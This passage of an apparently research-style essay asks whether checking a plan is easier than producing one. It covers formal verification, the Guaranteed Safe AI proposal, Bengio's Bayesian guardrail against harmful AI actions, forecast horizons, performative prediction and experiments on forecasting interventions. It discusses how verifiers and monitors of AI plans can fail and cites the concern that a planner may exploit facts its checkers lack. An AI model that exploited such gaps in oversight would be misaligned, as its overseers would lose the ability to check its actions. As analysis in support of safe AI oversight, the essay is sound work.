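Suppose a car park has 500 spaces and starts the day with 300 cars. Up to 60 cars leave each hour, and an attendant admits exactly as many as have left, so the car park can never overflow. But a checker who records only that up to 60 cars leave and up to 60 enter each hour has to allow for a net gain of 60. The calculated maximum is 480 after three hours and 540 after four, so the checker approves the plan for three hours but rejects it for four. Tracking the link between arrivals and departures would remove the error but would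 require a more detailed check.

A barrier certificate identifies a boundary that the system can't cross on its way to a harmful state. Suppose the level of fumes in a road tunnel starts at 50 units and becomes dangerous at 100. Traffic adds at most 40 units an hour, and fans remove fumes at an hourly rate equal to half the current level. At 90 units, the fans remove 45 an hour, more than traffic can add, so the level must fall. It therefore can't rise past 90 to reach 100. The checker can establish this without forecasting the traffic, but must trust the limit of 40 and the fans' removal rate.

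A similar argument can put a limit on a rare harm without simulation. Suppose the charging scheme gains one million euros in a month with probability 3/4 and loses one million with probability 1/4, independently of other months. It starts with a reserve of 13 million and stops if the money runs out. When x million euros remain, let V = (1/3)<sup>x</sup>. The average value of V after another month is

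3/4 × (1/3)<sup>x+1</sup> + 1/4 × (1/3)<sup>x−1</sup> = (1/3)<sup>x</sup>

so the average never changes. V is always positive and equals 1 when the reserve is empty, which means that the chance of running out can't exceed the starting value of V. That is (1/3)<sup>13</sup>, or about one in 1.6 million.

Other conservative checks restrict what a plan may change. *Davidad's Bold Plan for Alignment*, by Kolly and Segerie, gives an example from David Dalrymple, known as davidad, in which someone who knows little about music can still protect people's hearing by keeping the sound below 80 decibels. A checker can also ask whether people could undo the plan. In 2018 Victoria Krakovna and colleagues at DeepMind proposed penalising an AI agent for losing access to states it could still have reached if it had done nothing. The council can easily repeal a charge, but repeal won't necessarily reopen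 a shop that closed because of it, so the checker still needs to know which effects would last.

### When doing nothing passes

Computer Things points out that a system that does nothing satisfies every safety property that doesn't set a deadline for action. Schneider notes that a stricter rule also enforces any looser rule it implies, and the strictest possible rule permits nothing. Side-effect penalties that use inaction as the baseline have the same weakness, because doing nothing incurs no penalty by definition.

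Doing nothing is unsafe when harm will occur unless someone prevents it. If a reservoir is rising behind a weak dam, engineers must lower the water in time, so ruling out harm is no easier than confirming that their plan will work. City traffic is a less obvious case, because people are already breathing exhaust fumes. A checker who rejects a traffic charge because it might hurt shops, without considering the harm from the fumes, is favouring the current situation rather than comparing it with the plan.

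Rejecting a plan can also waste a good idea that needs only a small repair. Wu, Zheng and colleagues (2026), in *Grounding Generative Planners in Verifiable Logic*, address this problem for household robots. A language model writes a plan, and a logic program checks it against formal safety rules before the robot moves. If the plan breaks a rule, the program returns an explanation, for instance that a metal pot in a running microwave may cause sparks, and the language model revises the plan. If the program lacks a fact, it prompts the user for it.

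On a new set of home-safety tasks, Wu and colleagues' system took no hazardous actions and achieved 77.3% of its goal conditions, the highest share of any method they tested. It needed an average of 1.1 rounds of correction. A robot that refused every task would also have taken no hazardous actions, so the completion rate matters too. The safety guarantee depends on a description of the room from models that interpret images. If these models misidentify a metal pot as ceramic, the logic program may approve a hazardous plan.

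### Guaranteed safe AI

*Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues, 2024) proposes using such checks for much more powerful systems. In this approach, a world model describes how an AI's actions affect the world, a safety specification states which effects are acceptable, and a verifier tries to prove that the AI meets the specification within that model. Where certainty is impossible, the verifier can instead establish an upper limit on the probability of a violation. "Safety" here has its ordinary meaning, not Lamport's technical one.

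People wouldn't have to understand how the AI found its plan. If the verifier produces a formal proof, they can check the proof with a program of a few hundred lines. Checking a plan would then still be easier than finding one, but only once people had a world model and a specification they trusted. Dalrymple and colleagues want the model to cover every effect that matters to the specification, and preferably to include too many possibilities rather than too few.

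One objection is that the world is too complicated to model accurately. Dalrymple and colleagues reply that the model can include its own uncertainty. If the model's probability of being wrong at each step is at most ε, a plan that provably meets the specification in the model will meet it in the real world over n steps with probability at least (1 − ε)<sup>n</sup>. With a 1% chance of error each month, this lower bound is about 89% over a year but only 30% over ten years. Justifying the 1% also requires evidence about how well the model predicts real events.

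A small error in the probabilities can also greatly weaken a guarantee that depends on their exact values. If the charging scheme's chance of losing money in a month is really 1/3 instead of 1/4, its chance of ever exhausting the reserve is (1/2)<sup>13</sup>, or one in 8,192. That is almost 200 times the limit the checker calculated, although every step of the calculation was correct.

Because people's behaviour is especially hard to predict, Dalrymple and colleagues suggest that the model should list people's possible responses without giving them probabilities. The verifier must then show that the plan is acceptable under every response listed. This could work well for the rule about ambulances, which the toll system can follow however drivers behave. But if the share of drivers who give up their trips might be anywhere between a tenth and a quarter, the verifier can't guarantee that traffic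 will fall by a fifth. Listing a wider range of responses protects against more mistakes but also makes the verifier reject more good plans.

Dalrymple and colleagues also argue that if an AI can reliably carry out complicated plans that threaten humanity, the world must be predictable enough to model usefully. This argument is weaker for a fallible planner, which can cause harm it failed to predict. Even if an AI had an accurate model, people might not be able to inspect it, and the researchers accept that models of people may have to trade accuracy against intelligibility. More generally, they reply that every approach to safety relies on assumptions about the world, and that a formal model at least makes those assumptions explicit.

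The assumptions can be hard to check even when they are stated. In the version of Dalrymple's proposal that Kolly and Segerie describe, people would verify the world model line by line, with help from AI. The model would combine theories at many scales, and it is unclear how much of the biosphere and human civilisation it would need to include. Dalrymple expected the project to cost less than the Large Hadron Collider. The proposal relies on infra-Bayesianism, a theory that judges a plan by its worst result across a set of probability models. Kolly and Segerie report a claim that only three people fully understood the theory's main exposition. With so few qualified checkers, checking a plan would be too hard even if it took much less work than finding one.

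Another objection is that no one can write a complete specification of harm. Dalrymple and colleagues agree that "harm" is vague, and that a measurable substitute may stop matching real harm once an AI optimises for it. They suggest setting stricter conditions than necessary, combining several specifications, and having AI systems look for cases where two specifications disagree. They add that most other approaches to AI safety also need a formal statement of what the system should do. That is a fair reply to someone who prefers another approach, but it doesn't make an incomplete specification safe. For example, a plan could meet the 80-decibel limit, which protects the audience's hearing, and still leave a fire exit blocked.

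### Putting a limit on the probability of harm

*Can a Bayesian Oracle Prevent Harm from an Agent?* (Bengio, 2024) proposes checking actions against many hypotheses about the world, rather than assuming a single correct model. A system would update the probabilities of these hypotheses as evidence arrived and reject any action whose probability of harm might be too high. The aim is to limit the risk under the true hypothesis without knowing which one is true.

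Suppose the charge might push lorries onto a road beside a school, and the council has three hypotheses about how haulage firms will respond. The table gives the probability of each hypothesis and the chance of a serious accident if that hypothesis is true.

| Hypothesis | Probability on current evidence | Chance of an accident |
|---|---|---|
| Most lorries keep their routes | 90% | 0.1% |
| Some lorries use the school road | 9% | 2% |
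| Most lorries use the school road | 1% | 50% |

The average risk is about 0.8%. A more cautious checker would use the highest risk under any hypothesis that is still plausible. That risk is 2% if "plausible" means a probability of at least 5%, and 50% if it means at least 1%. A council that tolerates a 3% risk would accept the plan under the first definition and reject it under the second. A checker that counts more hypotheses as plausible will reject safe plans more often.

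More evidence should ease this trade-off. Bengio's limits rely on results showing that, under suitable conditions, the probabilities eventually concentrate on the true hypothesis. But two hypotheses can give the same predictions for everything that has happened so far and different ones for a plan nobody has tried, in which case ordinary traffic data may never show which is right. If the true hypothesis isn't among the candidates, even the highest risk estimate in the table may be too low.

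Bengio also proposes that the system keep several interpretations of the safety specification, so that it doesn't commit to a wrong one. In 2025 he founded LawZero, a non-profit that aims to develop an AI without goals of its own. One purpose of this AI is to estimate the risks of other systems' actions and block dangerous ones. Such a guardrail could judge a plan without proposing a better one, but it would still need to predict the plan's possible consequences well.

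### Harms nobody thought to list

Some omissions are easy to repair because people already know about the dangers and have written them down. Wu and colleagues had a language model search safety documents and draft formal rules for an expert to approve, quoting the sentences that supported each rule. They produced 92 rules in two days and found that existing tests of household robots had neglected chemical and food-safety hazards.

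Chlorofluorocarbons, or CFCs, are a harder case. In the 1920s refrigerators used poisonous gases such as ammonia and sulphur dioxide, and leaks sometimes killed people. Thomas Midgley and his colleagues at General Motors developed CFCs as a replacement. In 1930 Midgley showed that they were neither very toxic nor flammable by inhaling one and using his breath to put out a candle. CFCs therefore passed the checks that mattered to anyone choosing a refrigerant.

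In 1974 the chemists Mario Molina and Sherwood Rowland argued that CFCs would drift up to the stratosphere, where sunlight would release their chlorine. The chlorine would then destroy ozone, which protects life from ultraviolet radiation. The chemical stability that made CFCs safe in a kitchen also let them last long enough to reach the stratosphere. In 1985 the British Antarctic Survey reported a severe seasonal loss of ozone over Antarctica. The loss was much larger than models had predicted, partly because the models had left out reactions on the surfaces of polar clouds.

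A longer specification might not have helped in 1930. Even if someone had added "must not increase ultraviolet radiation at ground level", the checker would have needed a model that included the chlorine reactions. Without them, the checker could have produced a formal proof that CFCs were safe. Calculating a wider set of possible outcomes wouldn't have helped either, unless the set allowed for chemistry that nobody had described.

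A cruder rule, banning large releases of any new gas that persists for decades, would have stopped CFCs without anyone having to predict their effects. It would also have blocked harmless gases, and households would have had to keep refrigerators with poisonous coolants until someone found another replacement. The rule's value therefore depends on how often persistent new gases cause serious harm, which nobody could have estimated well in 1930.

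David Collingridge described the general problem, now called Collingridge's dilemma, in *The Social Control of Technology* (1980). While a technology is new, people can change it easily but don't know enough about its effects to see why they should. By the time the harm is clear, the technology is so widespread that changing it is slow and expensive. For example, industries had relied on CFCs for decades before governments agreed to limit them in the Montreal Protocol of 1987. Some of the gas already in the air would remain for about a century.

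Collingridge recommended choosing options that people can easily correct if they turn out to be wrong. A month's trial on one bridge, of the kind that Drexler's model calls for, follows this advice. It would be easy to stop, but a month is too short to show whether firms will move out of the city. By the time the council could see that firms had left, repealing the charge might not bring them back.

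## Measurements of how far ahead weather, markets and lives can be predicted

A council that can't wait to see whether firms leave the city has to predict whether they will. How far ahead anyone can predict depends on the system. Small errors in a weather forecast grow until the forecast is useless. In markets and elections, people react to the forecast. A teenager's school grades or the spread of a joke online can depend on events that nobody recorded, or that hadn't happened at the time of the prediction.

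### Errors that keep doubling

In 1961 the meteorologist Edward Lorenz restarted a computer simulation of the weather from the middle of an earlier run. He typed in 0.506 where the computer had stored 0.506127. The new run followed the old one for a while, then diverged until the two no longer resembled each other. Mathematicians call systems that magnify small differences like this chaotic.

Suppose an initial error e<sub>0</sub> grows at a constant rate λ, so that after time t it has reached e<sub>0</sub>e<sup>λt</sup>. The forecast is useful until the error reaches E, the largest that the user can tolerate. Setting e<sub>0</sub>e<sup>λt</sup> equal to E and taking logarithms gives the horizon:

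t = (1/λ) × ln(E/e<sub>0</sub>)

Halving the initial error extends the horizon by (ln 2)/λ, the time an error takes to double, so better measurements lengthen a forecast slowly. *Atmospheric Predictability Beyond 30 Days with Machine Learning* (Vonich and Hakim, 2025) traces the familiar two-week limit on weather forecasts to a 1966 study by Jule Charney and colleagues, who found a doubling time of five days in an early model of the atmosphere. If thermometers are off by 0.5°C and a forecast becomes useless at an error of 4°C, the error has to double three times, which takes 15 days at that rate. A 30-day forecast would need measurements eight times as accurate, and a 60-day forecast 512 times as accurate.

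Lorenz argued in 1969 that in the real atmosphere, each halving of the initial error extends the forecast by less time than the one before, because errors in small features such as gusts grow faster than errors in large ones such as storms. The table compares this case with the previous one, assuming for illustration that each gain in the real atmosphere is half as long as the last.

| Initial error | Horizon if errors always double in 5 days | Horizon if smaller errors double faster |
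|---|---|---|
| 0.5°C | 15 days | 15 days |
| 0.25°C | 20 days | 17.5 days |
| 0.125°C | 25 days | 18.8 days |
| 0.0625°C | 30 days | 19.4 days |

In the right-hand column, the forecast horizon stays below 20 days no matter how accurate the measurements are. Lorenz later acknowledged that his 1969 model left out processes that matter for estimating the real limit. Vonich and Hakim cite more realistic simulations in which errors stopped growing after about 17 days in the middle latitudes and more than 20 days in the tropics.

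They then tested the limit with GraphCast, a Google DeepMind model that learned to forecast from past weather. For 732 starting times in 2020, they adjusted the starting conditions until the forecast matched the weather that had followed. This cut the average error at ten days by 86%. For a smaller set of 61 forecasts, they adjusted the starting conditions to fit 32 days of weather. These forecasts met a common standard of usefulness for 27.5 days and still had detectable skill at 33 days.

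No forecaster could have done this at the time, because the method uses data on the later weather. Some of the adjustments also compensated for GraphCast's faults. When Vonich and Hakim gave the same starting conditions to another model, Pangu-Weather, its errors fell by at most 21%. Their results show that suitable starting conditions exist, but not whether anyone could find them in advance.

Another reason to doubt that such models can reveal the atmosphere's predictability limit is that they don't reproduce the rapid growth of very small errors, as Hassanzadeh, Li and colleagues (2026) found in *Missing the Butterfly and Predicting the Past*. Their models could also predict earlier weather from later weather. One was useful for 9.1 days into the future and 6.5 days into the past, although running the physics backwards should make errors explode. *Butterfly Effect and the Kinetic Energy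 Cascade* (2026) tested four recent AI models and found that they also captured the fast early growth poorly.

Hassanzadeh and colleagues attribute this to training data that leave out small, fast events. The models learn how those events usually affect large weather patterns without inheriting the errors of simulating them. Versions of Pangu-Weather that advance 24 hours at a time gave useful forecasts for 9.3 days. A version that advances one hour at a time did so for only 2.0 days, but the growth of its small errors was much closer to what physics predicts. So a coarse model can forecast better and still greatly overestimate how much perfect measurements would extend forecasts.

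Even past the forecast horizon, a forecaster knows the long-run averages. Nobody can predict whether it will rain on a particular Monday three months from now, but records show how often it rains in that month. A checker can therefore judge a plan to build a reservoir, which depends on rainfall over decades, more easily than a plan to hold an outdoor concert on that Monday.

### Forecasts that change what they predict

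A weather forecast doesn't change the weather, but a forecast of what people will do can change what they do. The sociologist Robert K. Merton described in 1948 how a false rumour that a bank will fail can lead its customers to withdraw their money, which makes it fail. A forecast can also prevent what it predicts. If a council announces that the town centre will be jammed on Saturday, enough people may stay at home to keep the streets clear. Similarly, if traders knew that a share would be worth 10% more next week, they would buy it now and push up today's price, leaving little of the predicted rise.

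Models can also change market prices. *Machine Learning as Performative Materialist Practice* (2026) describes a study by Donald MacKenzie and Yuval Millo of the Black-Scholes-Merton model for pricing options, which are contracts that give the right to buy or sell something later at an agreed price. They concluded that the model "made itself true" because traders used it, which brought prices closer to its predictions. Checking the model against those prices would therefore have measured its influence as well as its accuracy.

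In 1976 the economist Robert Lucas made a related objection to judging a new policy from past data. People's habits depend partly on the policies they expect, so a change of policy can alter the pattern the forecaster relied on. Suppose the council's records show that drivers hardly respond when petrol prices rise for a few months. The same drivers might respond strongly to a permanent charge by changing jobs or moving house. With more data from the old policy, the council could measure the old pattern more precisely, but it still wouldn't know how that pattern will change.

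Oskar Morgenstern argued in 1928 that accurate economic forecasts are generally impossible, because publishing them can make them false. In 1954 Emile Grunberg and Franco Modigliani, and separately Herbert Simon, proved that a forecast can still come true if it allows for people's reactions to it.

Suppose that when the council predicts x thousand cars, 120 − x/2 thousand arrive. A forecast of 100,000 keeps many drivers away and only 70,000 come, while a forecast of 70,000 brings 85,000. But a forecast of 80,000 brings exactly 80,000. Mathematicians call a value that a rule leaves unchanged a fixed point.

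The proof doesn't need this particular formula. Suppose the city can hold at most 150,000 cars. The true number can't be below a forecast of zero or above a forecast of 150,000. So as the council's forecast rises from zero to 150,000, the outcome goes from being at or above the forecast to being at or below it. If people's reactions change without sudden jumps, the outcome must equal the forecast for at least one forecast in that range.

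The council can know that such a forecast exists without knowing what it is. If the drivers react three times as strongly, a forecast of 80,000 can still come true, but a forecast of 82,000 brings 77,000 cars. If the council then predicts 77,000 for the next day, 84,500 arrive, and its errors keep growing as long as it uses each day's count as the next day's forecast. There may also be several fixed points. For example, either "the bank is safe" or "the bank will fail" can come true if enough customers believe it.

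Juan Carlos Perdomo and colleagues gave the problem a general mathematical form in 2020 and named it performative prediction. They distinguish a stable forecasting rule from an optimal one. A rule is stable if no other rule would better predict the outcomes that follow from using the first. It is optimal if no other rule would have a smaller error when each is judged on the outcomes it would cause.

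Perdomo (2025), in *Revisiting the Predictability of Performative, Social Events*, proves that forecasters can find calibrated predictions even when reactions to them jump. Predictions are calibrated if, for example, events given a 30% chance happen about 30% of the time. The method sometimes chooses between forecasts at random, and its error after n observed outcomes shrinks in proportion to 1/√n. That helps a bank that predicts thousands of loan repayments a year, but a council introducing its first road charge has no such series of outcomes to learn from.

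Perdomo also shows that a calibrated forecast can be almost worthless. In his example, the forecast changes the chance of the event, making it one percentage point higher than any forecast of 50% or less and one point lower than any forecast above 50%, so no single forecast is exactly right. A forecaster who switches at random between 50% and slightly more is right on average, but these forecasts don't help predict when the event will happen, and their average squared error is about 0.25. Always predicting 0% would make the true chance 1% and cut the error to 0.01. A checker who only compares past forecasts with outcomes could approve the random forecasts and never learn that a much better choice was available.

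### School grades and retweets

The Fragile Families Challenge tested how well researchers could predict individual lives, using a study that had followed thousands of children born around 2000 in large American cities. Researchers received data from each child's birth to age nine and tried to predict six outcomes at age 15: the child's school grades and perseverance, the family's material hardship and any eviction, and whether the main carer had lost a job or taken part in job training. The organisers withheld some of the outcomes and used them to score the entries.

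In *Measuring the predictability of life outcomes with a scientific mass collaboration* (2020), Salganik, Lundberg and colleagues reported that the best predictions from 160 teams were only slightly better than those of a simple benchmark, a regression with four variables. The measure of success was R<sup>2</sup>, the share by which a prediction reduces the squared error compared with always guessing the average, so 0 means no improvement and 1 means perfect prediction. The best scores were 0.23 for material hardship, 0.19 for grades and no more than 0.06 for the other four outcomes. A score of 0.19 reduces the typical error by only about 10%, since √0.81 is 0.9.

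*The InterModel Vigorish (IMV) as a flexible and portable approach* points out that R<sup>2</sup> values are hard to compare across three of the outcomes, because these were yes-or-no events with very different frequencies, from 6% for eviction to 23% for job training. Salganik and colleagues found that the size of the error depended strongly on which family the teams were predicting and only weakly on the method they used.

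Sara McLanahan, one of the organisers, told Princeton SPIA (2020) that either luck plays a major role in people's lives or social scientists' theories lack important variables. Lundberg, Brown-Weinstock and colleagues (2024), in *The origins of unpredictability in life outcome prediction tasks*, investigated by interviewing 40 of the families. They divided the average squared error into two parts. With Y for a child's grades, X for everything on record about the child and f(X) for the prediction,

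E[(Y − f(X))<sup>2</sup>] = E[Var(Y | X)] + E[(f(X) − E[Y | X])<sup>2</sup>]

The first part, irreducible error, is how much grades vary among children with identical records. The second, learning error, is how far the prediction misses the average for those children. Studying more children would reduce learning error. Recording more facts about each child would reduce irreducible error but could increase learning error, because the researchers would have more patterns to sort out. The grades task already had 12,942 facts per child and only 2,121 children to learn from.

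Irreducible error depends on what the study recorded, so it is not necessarily a limit in principle. A girl called Lola did better than the best model predicted, perhaps because an elderly neighbour had got her ready for school each morning. The study could have asked about that. For a boy called Charles, the model predicted a grade average of 3.15 out of 4, but he got 1.75. He spent one term attending online school from the basement, where he played video games, and the study could not have recorded that when he was nine. Better data might have helped predict such a lapse, but hardly its timing.

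New kinds of data may change the limits on predicting people's lives. *Large language models predict cognition and education* reports that language models can predict these outcomes from people's essays about as well as, or better than, genetic data or expert assessments can. But the people studied were born in Britain in 1958, so the result may not hold for today's pupils.

Lundberg and colleagues note that predictions about groups can be good even when predictions about individuals are poor. If each of 100,000 drivers independently has a one-in-four chance of giving up the trip, nobody can say which drivers will, but the total will almost certainly be within 500 of 25,000. The bigger problem for the council would be an error in the one-in-four figure, which would apply to every driver and so wouldn't average out.

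Totals also become harder to predict when people copy one another. In *Exploring limits to prediction in complex social systems*, Martin, Hofman and colleagues (2016) used 852 million Twitter posts to predict how often users would pass on a posted link, given only information available before it was posted. Their best model reached an R<sup>2</sup> of 0.48. How widely a user's earlier posts had spread predicted sharing almost as well as all the other information combined.

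To separate missing data from chance, Martin and colleagues simulated a similar network in which they knew exactly how contagious each post was and who had started it. When all posts were equally contagious, a perfect forecaster reached about 0.93. When contagiousness varied by 15%, the figure fell to 0.60, because the more contagious posts had less predictable results. Small errors in estimating contagiousness lowered it further. Even without those errors, chance in how posts spread limited the forecasts, and no extra data about the post or its author could remove that limit. The simulation is much simpler than Twitter, so its exact figures matter less than how quickly they fell.

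### Past the horizon

A prediction horizon limits the planner as well as the checker. If a plan depends on the weather on one day next year, neither can know that it will work, even if the planner has the better model. If errors double every five days, measurements a thousand times as accurate extend a forecast by only about 50 days. If small errors grow faster, as in the table's right-hand column, the same improvement adds less than five days. Yudkowsky's argument that a planner may rely on facts its checkers lack is therefore weaker here, because even a much better-informed planner can't foresee such an outcome.

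The checker may still have a practical disadvantage within the horizon. If its measurements are four times less accurate than the planner's, it can predict two doubling times, or ten days, less far ahead. The planner could justifiably make forecasts for those ten days that the checker can't confirm.

A plan that responds to what happens can succeed even beyond the forecast horizon. Suppose a room cools each hour by a tenth of the difference between the indoor and outdoor temperatures, and a heater can warm it by 4°C an hour. If the outdoor temperature stays above −20°C, a thermostat that switches the heater on and off can keep the room near 20°C all winter without a weather forecast. To check this plan, an engineer needs to know that the thermometer works, how quickly the heater responds and how cold the winters get.

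The council could use a similar rule. Suppose traffic starts at 100,000 cars, and each month the council raises the charge by 20 cents for every thousand cars above 80,000, or lowers it by the same amount for every thousand below. Nobody knows how strongly drivers will react, but the checker is confident that each extra euro keeps between 2,000 and 8,000 cars away. If the true number is s thousand, the gap between actual traffic and the target changes each month by a factor of

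1 − 0.2s

This lies between 0.6 and −0.6, so the gap shrinks by at least 40% a month. After six months, traffic is within about 1,000 cars of the target. The council doesn't have to predict whether the final charge will be €2.50 or €10, and the rule also corrects for unforeseen changes in fuel prices.

The checker still needs to know something about how drivers respond to the charge. If each euro kept 12,000 cars away, the factor would be −1.4, and traffic would swing further from the target every month. The same could happen if drivers took several months to respond, because the council would keep raising the charge before it saw the effect of the last increase. Lucas's objection also applies, because drivers who know the rule may behave differently from those in the checker's data. Even so, knowing a limit on how strongly and how quickly drivers react requires much less information than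 knowing the traffic on a given date.

Martin and colleagues call it "peeking" when a forecaster waits to see how something starts before predicting how it will end, and they note that this generally works much better than predicting beforehand. A film's opening weekend, for example, is a good guide to its total earnings, but by then the studio has already made the film. People who must commit to a plan before any results come in can instead look for one that does acceptably well across many possible futures.

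### Whether unforeseeable effects count

Even a successful traffic charge would have effects that nobody could trace. It would make some people arrive home a few minutes earlier or later, and small differences in timing change which children people conceive. Those children would affect other people's lives, and the effects would continue for centuries. Philosophers call our ignorance of such effects cluelessness, and they disagree about whether it matters when we judge an act.

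In *Consequentialism and Cluelessness* (2000), James Lenman argues that our inability to foresee distant consequences is a problem for consequentialism, the view that whether an act is right depends on its consequences. He imagines a bandit in ancient Germany who spares a pregnant woman whose distant descendants include Adolf Hitler. The bandit could foresee only a tiny fraction of the effects. If all the effects count, we have almost no idea whether any act was right, and Lenman takes this as a reason to think that morality must rest on something other than consequences.

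One reply is that people should choose by expected value, which weights each possible result by its probability. The bandit had no more reason to think that sparing the woman would lead to a tyrant than that killing her would. In *Cluelessness* (2016), Hilary Greaves defends this reply for such cases, which she calls simple cluelessness. The unknown effects may be enormous, but they are as likely to favour one option as the other, so they cancel out when the options are compared. On this view, the council's checker can ignore the charge's effects on who will be born.

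Greaves thinks other cases are harder. Sometimes people have specific reasons to expect large indirect effects in both directions but no good way to weigh them. Saving children's lives, for example, may change the future size of a population, and there are arguments that this would be good and that it would be bad. She calls this complex cluelessness, and here it seems arbitrary to assume that the effects cancel. A road charge might attract families to a quieter city or drive away the firms that employ them, and either could shape the region for generations. If a checker must settle which is more likely before approving the charge, it may never approve anything. It couldn't justify rejecting the charge on these grounds either, because leaving the traffic as it is would also have long-term effects.

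## Experiments on predicting what an intervention will do

Several experiments have tested checkers on actions whose effects appear soon enough to measure. People or language models judged the proposed actions without knowing the results, and researchers compared their judgements with what happened when someone carried out the actions. These experiments come closest to directly testing whether a checker can tell good plans from bad ones.

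In *Predicting Experimental Results*, DellaVigna and Pope (2018) gave participants a deliberately dull task: pressing the "a" and "b" keys alternately for ten minutes. Each pair of presses scored a point, and the reward varied from group to group. Just over 200 academic economists saw the average scores for groups paid nothing, one cent and ten cents per hundred points. They then predicted the average score under 15 other treatments, such as a donation to charity or a payment delayed by two weeks.

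The average of the economists' forecasts was close to the results and more accurate than 96% of the individual forecasts. Economists with more citations or higher academic rank did no better than the rest. As a group, the economists came closer to the true scores than non-experts, but they were no better at ranking the treatments.

Bowen (2022), in *Simple models predict behavior at least as well as behavioral scientists*, compared the economists' forecasts with straight lines drawn between the three results the economists had seen. The lines predicted scores from expected pay alone, ignoring delays and wording. The typical error was about 223 points for both the individual economists and the lines, in a task where people earning one cent per hundred points scored 2,029. The economists expected a two-week delay in payment to lower scores by 71 points, but it lowered them by 25. Bowen scored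 the economists individually, so their average forecast may still have been more accurate than the lines.

If a council knew how many cars would come at charges of zero, two and ten euros, it might predict the effect of a five-euro charge about as well as an economist by drawing a line between the points, but it doesn't have those measurements.

### Gym visits and flu jabs

In *Megastudies improve the impact of applied behavioural science* (2021), Katherine Milkman and colleagues tested 53 four-week programmes of messages and small rewards on 61,293 members of an American gym chain. Members in the comparison group went to the gym 1.48 times a week. Twenty-four programmes produced a statistically significant increase, of between 0.14 and 0.40 visits a week. The best one gave people a small reward for returning after a missed workout.

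The 547 outside forecasters were 301 lay people, 156 public-health academics and 90 people who worked for behavioural-science companies (Inverse, *Habit Forming*). *Megastudy scepticism* (Collins, 2022) reports that they failed to predict which programmes would work best, and that all three groups expected effects roughly ten times too large.

Bowen calculates that the practitioners expected the average programme to add 2.5 visits a week, but it added only one every six weeks. Predicting no effect would have been far more accurate. However, the 2.5 may be a forecast of total visits, including the 1.48 that members made anyway. The forecasts that Collins lists are nearly twenty times too large if they are increases and about ten times too large if they are totals, and the second figure matches his summary. Even if the 2.5 is a total, the practitioners expected about one extra visit a week,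 which is six times too many, and predicting no effect would still have been closer.

However, a forecast of "no effect" for every programme can't help anyone choose between them. We can also be less sure whether the forecasters could rank the programmes than the headline result suggests. Collins points out that each person judged only three programmes, so each programme got five forecasts from practitioners. The results were also noisy. With about a thousand members in each programme, even the best one was statistically distinguishable from fewer than half of the others. A forecaster who knew the true order could therefore have predicted the measured order poorly.

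A later study of flu vaccination was a better test of ranking. Nearly 700,000 pharmacy customers received one of 22 sets of text messages or none, and the average set raised vaccination by 2.1 people per hundred. This time the forecasters judged all 22 sets. Collins reports that lay people's predictions had a correlation of 0.6 with the actual vaccination rates, where 1 is a perfect match and 0 is no relationship. Predictions by scientists who had designed some of the messages showed no correlation. Neither group identified the most effective message, which told patients that a vaccine was "waiting for you".

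The scientists had made plans of just this kind, but that experience didn't help them judge the plans on the list. There were only 24 of them, though, so the test could have missed a modest skill. Bowen and Collins also disagree about how accurately the scientists predicted the size of the effect. Bowen calculates that they expected more than twice the true effect, while Collins says they underestimated it by about a quarter. A few very high guesses could have raised Bowen's average.

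The organisers had already removed many of the weaker designs. *A guide to megastudies* (Duckworth and Milkman, 2022) explains that they received more than 30 and kept nine, each with one or more message sets, partly by forecasting which would have the most impact. If those forecasts were any good, the remaining messages were harder to rank, and the study doesn't count success at spotting the bad designs.

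Bowen also examined forecasts of 126 trials run by two American "nudge units", teams that try to change behaviour with small adjustments such as a reworded letter. The 237 forecasters expected the average nudge to raise the share of people doing what the unit wanted by 5 percentage points, but the actual increase was 1.6 points. Forecasters who had run more than five such trials overestimated by less, but still by 2.2 points. Collins describes the same research differently, saying that academics were too optimistic and practitioners weren't.

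### Research ideas before and after the work

A research proposal is also a plan, and reviewers often judge it before anyone does the work. *The Ideation–Execution Gap* (Si, Hashimoto and Yang, 2025) followed 43 proposals for new ways of prompting language models. Human experts had written 19, and a system based on the language model Claude 3.5 Sonnet had written 24. Reviewers had already scored the proposals out of ten. The team assigned each proposal at random to a researcher working on that topic, who spent about 100 hours carrying it out and wrote a short paper. New reviewers then scored the papers without knowing where the ideas had come from.

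| Average score | Before the work | After the work |
|---|---|---|
| Overall, AI ideas | 5.4 | 3.4 |
| Overall, human ideas | 4.6 | 4.0 |
| Effectiveness, AI ideas | 6.0 | 4.1 |
| Effectiveness, human ideas | 4.8 | 4.8 |

The AI ideas scored significantly higher at first, but their scores then fell much more than those of the other ideas. They finished slightly behind, although with 43 projects the difference could be due to chance. A funder who relied on the first scores would have favoured the AI ideas without getting better projects.

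The first scores didn't predict the later ones well within each group either. The correlation between the first and later overall scores was −0.09 for the AI ideas and 0.16 for the human ones. With so few projects, the study could easily have missed a true correlation of 0.3. The later scores were also opinions, from different reviewers, and disagreement among reviewers would make the first scores look less predictive than they were.

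Si and colleagues compared the reviewers' comments from before and after the work was done. Beforehand, reviewers often assumed that the method would succeed and judged how interesting it would be if it did. One admitted that the outcome was "pretty hard to predict". Afterwards, reviewers could see the results, and they also criticised missing comparisons with earlier methods and high computing costs. Careful reviewers could have noticed some of these problems in the proposals, which supports Wentworth's view that checkers often don't know what to look for. Other flaws take only a moment to confirm, such as one AI proposal's plan to run tests on a dataset that didn't exist.

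The researchers who carried out the proposals had to change some details. In six AI proposals, they replaced costly evaluations by human judges with automatic ones, which may have made the papers less convincing. But when Si and colleagues excluded those six, the AI ideas' scores still fell significantly more than the human ideas' scores.

A checker can also predict which of two ideas will work better, rather than score one idea at a time. Wen, Si and colleagues (2025), in *Predicting Empirical AI Research Outcomes with Language Models*, took pairs of competing methods from conference papers and asked which had won on more of the paper's benchmarks, or standard tests. Five experts judged each of 45 pairs, spending a combined 45 minutes or so on each pair. Checking a pair this way took far less work than carrying out either idea, but the experts' majority verdict was right only 48.9% of the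 time, no better than tossing a coin.

A version of the language model GPT-4.1 that was trained on the results of 6,000 earlier pairs and could search older papers was right on 64.4% of the same pairs. It got 29 right and the experts got 22, but the sample was small. On the full set of 1,585 pairs, it scored 77%, while models without the training did no better than guessing. *Predicting Empirical AI Research Outcomes* also reports that the trained model got 21 of 33 comparisons from unpublished projects right. Guessing would do at least that well about 8% of the time.

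Researchers seldom publish a new method that performs worse than the old ones, so a model tested on published papers could score well by always choosing the newer idea. Wen and colleagues checked for this and found that accuracy hardly depended on whether the newer idea had performed better, though they can't rule out every such shortcut. *Teaching Language Models to Forecast Research Success Through Comparative Idea Evaluation* (2026) applies the same approach to much smaller models, using results from public leaderboards.

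The trained model gave its answer without reasons. When Wen and colleagues trained it to write out its reasoning first, accuracy fell to about 48%. A council using the version without reasons would learn which of two charging schemes was more likely to work, but not which assumption to question or what to fix.

### AI forecasters

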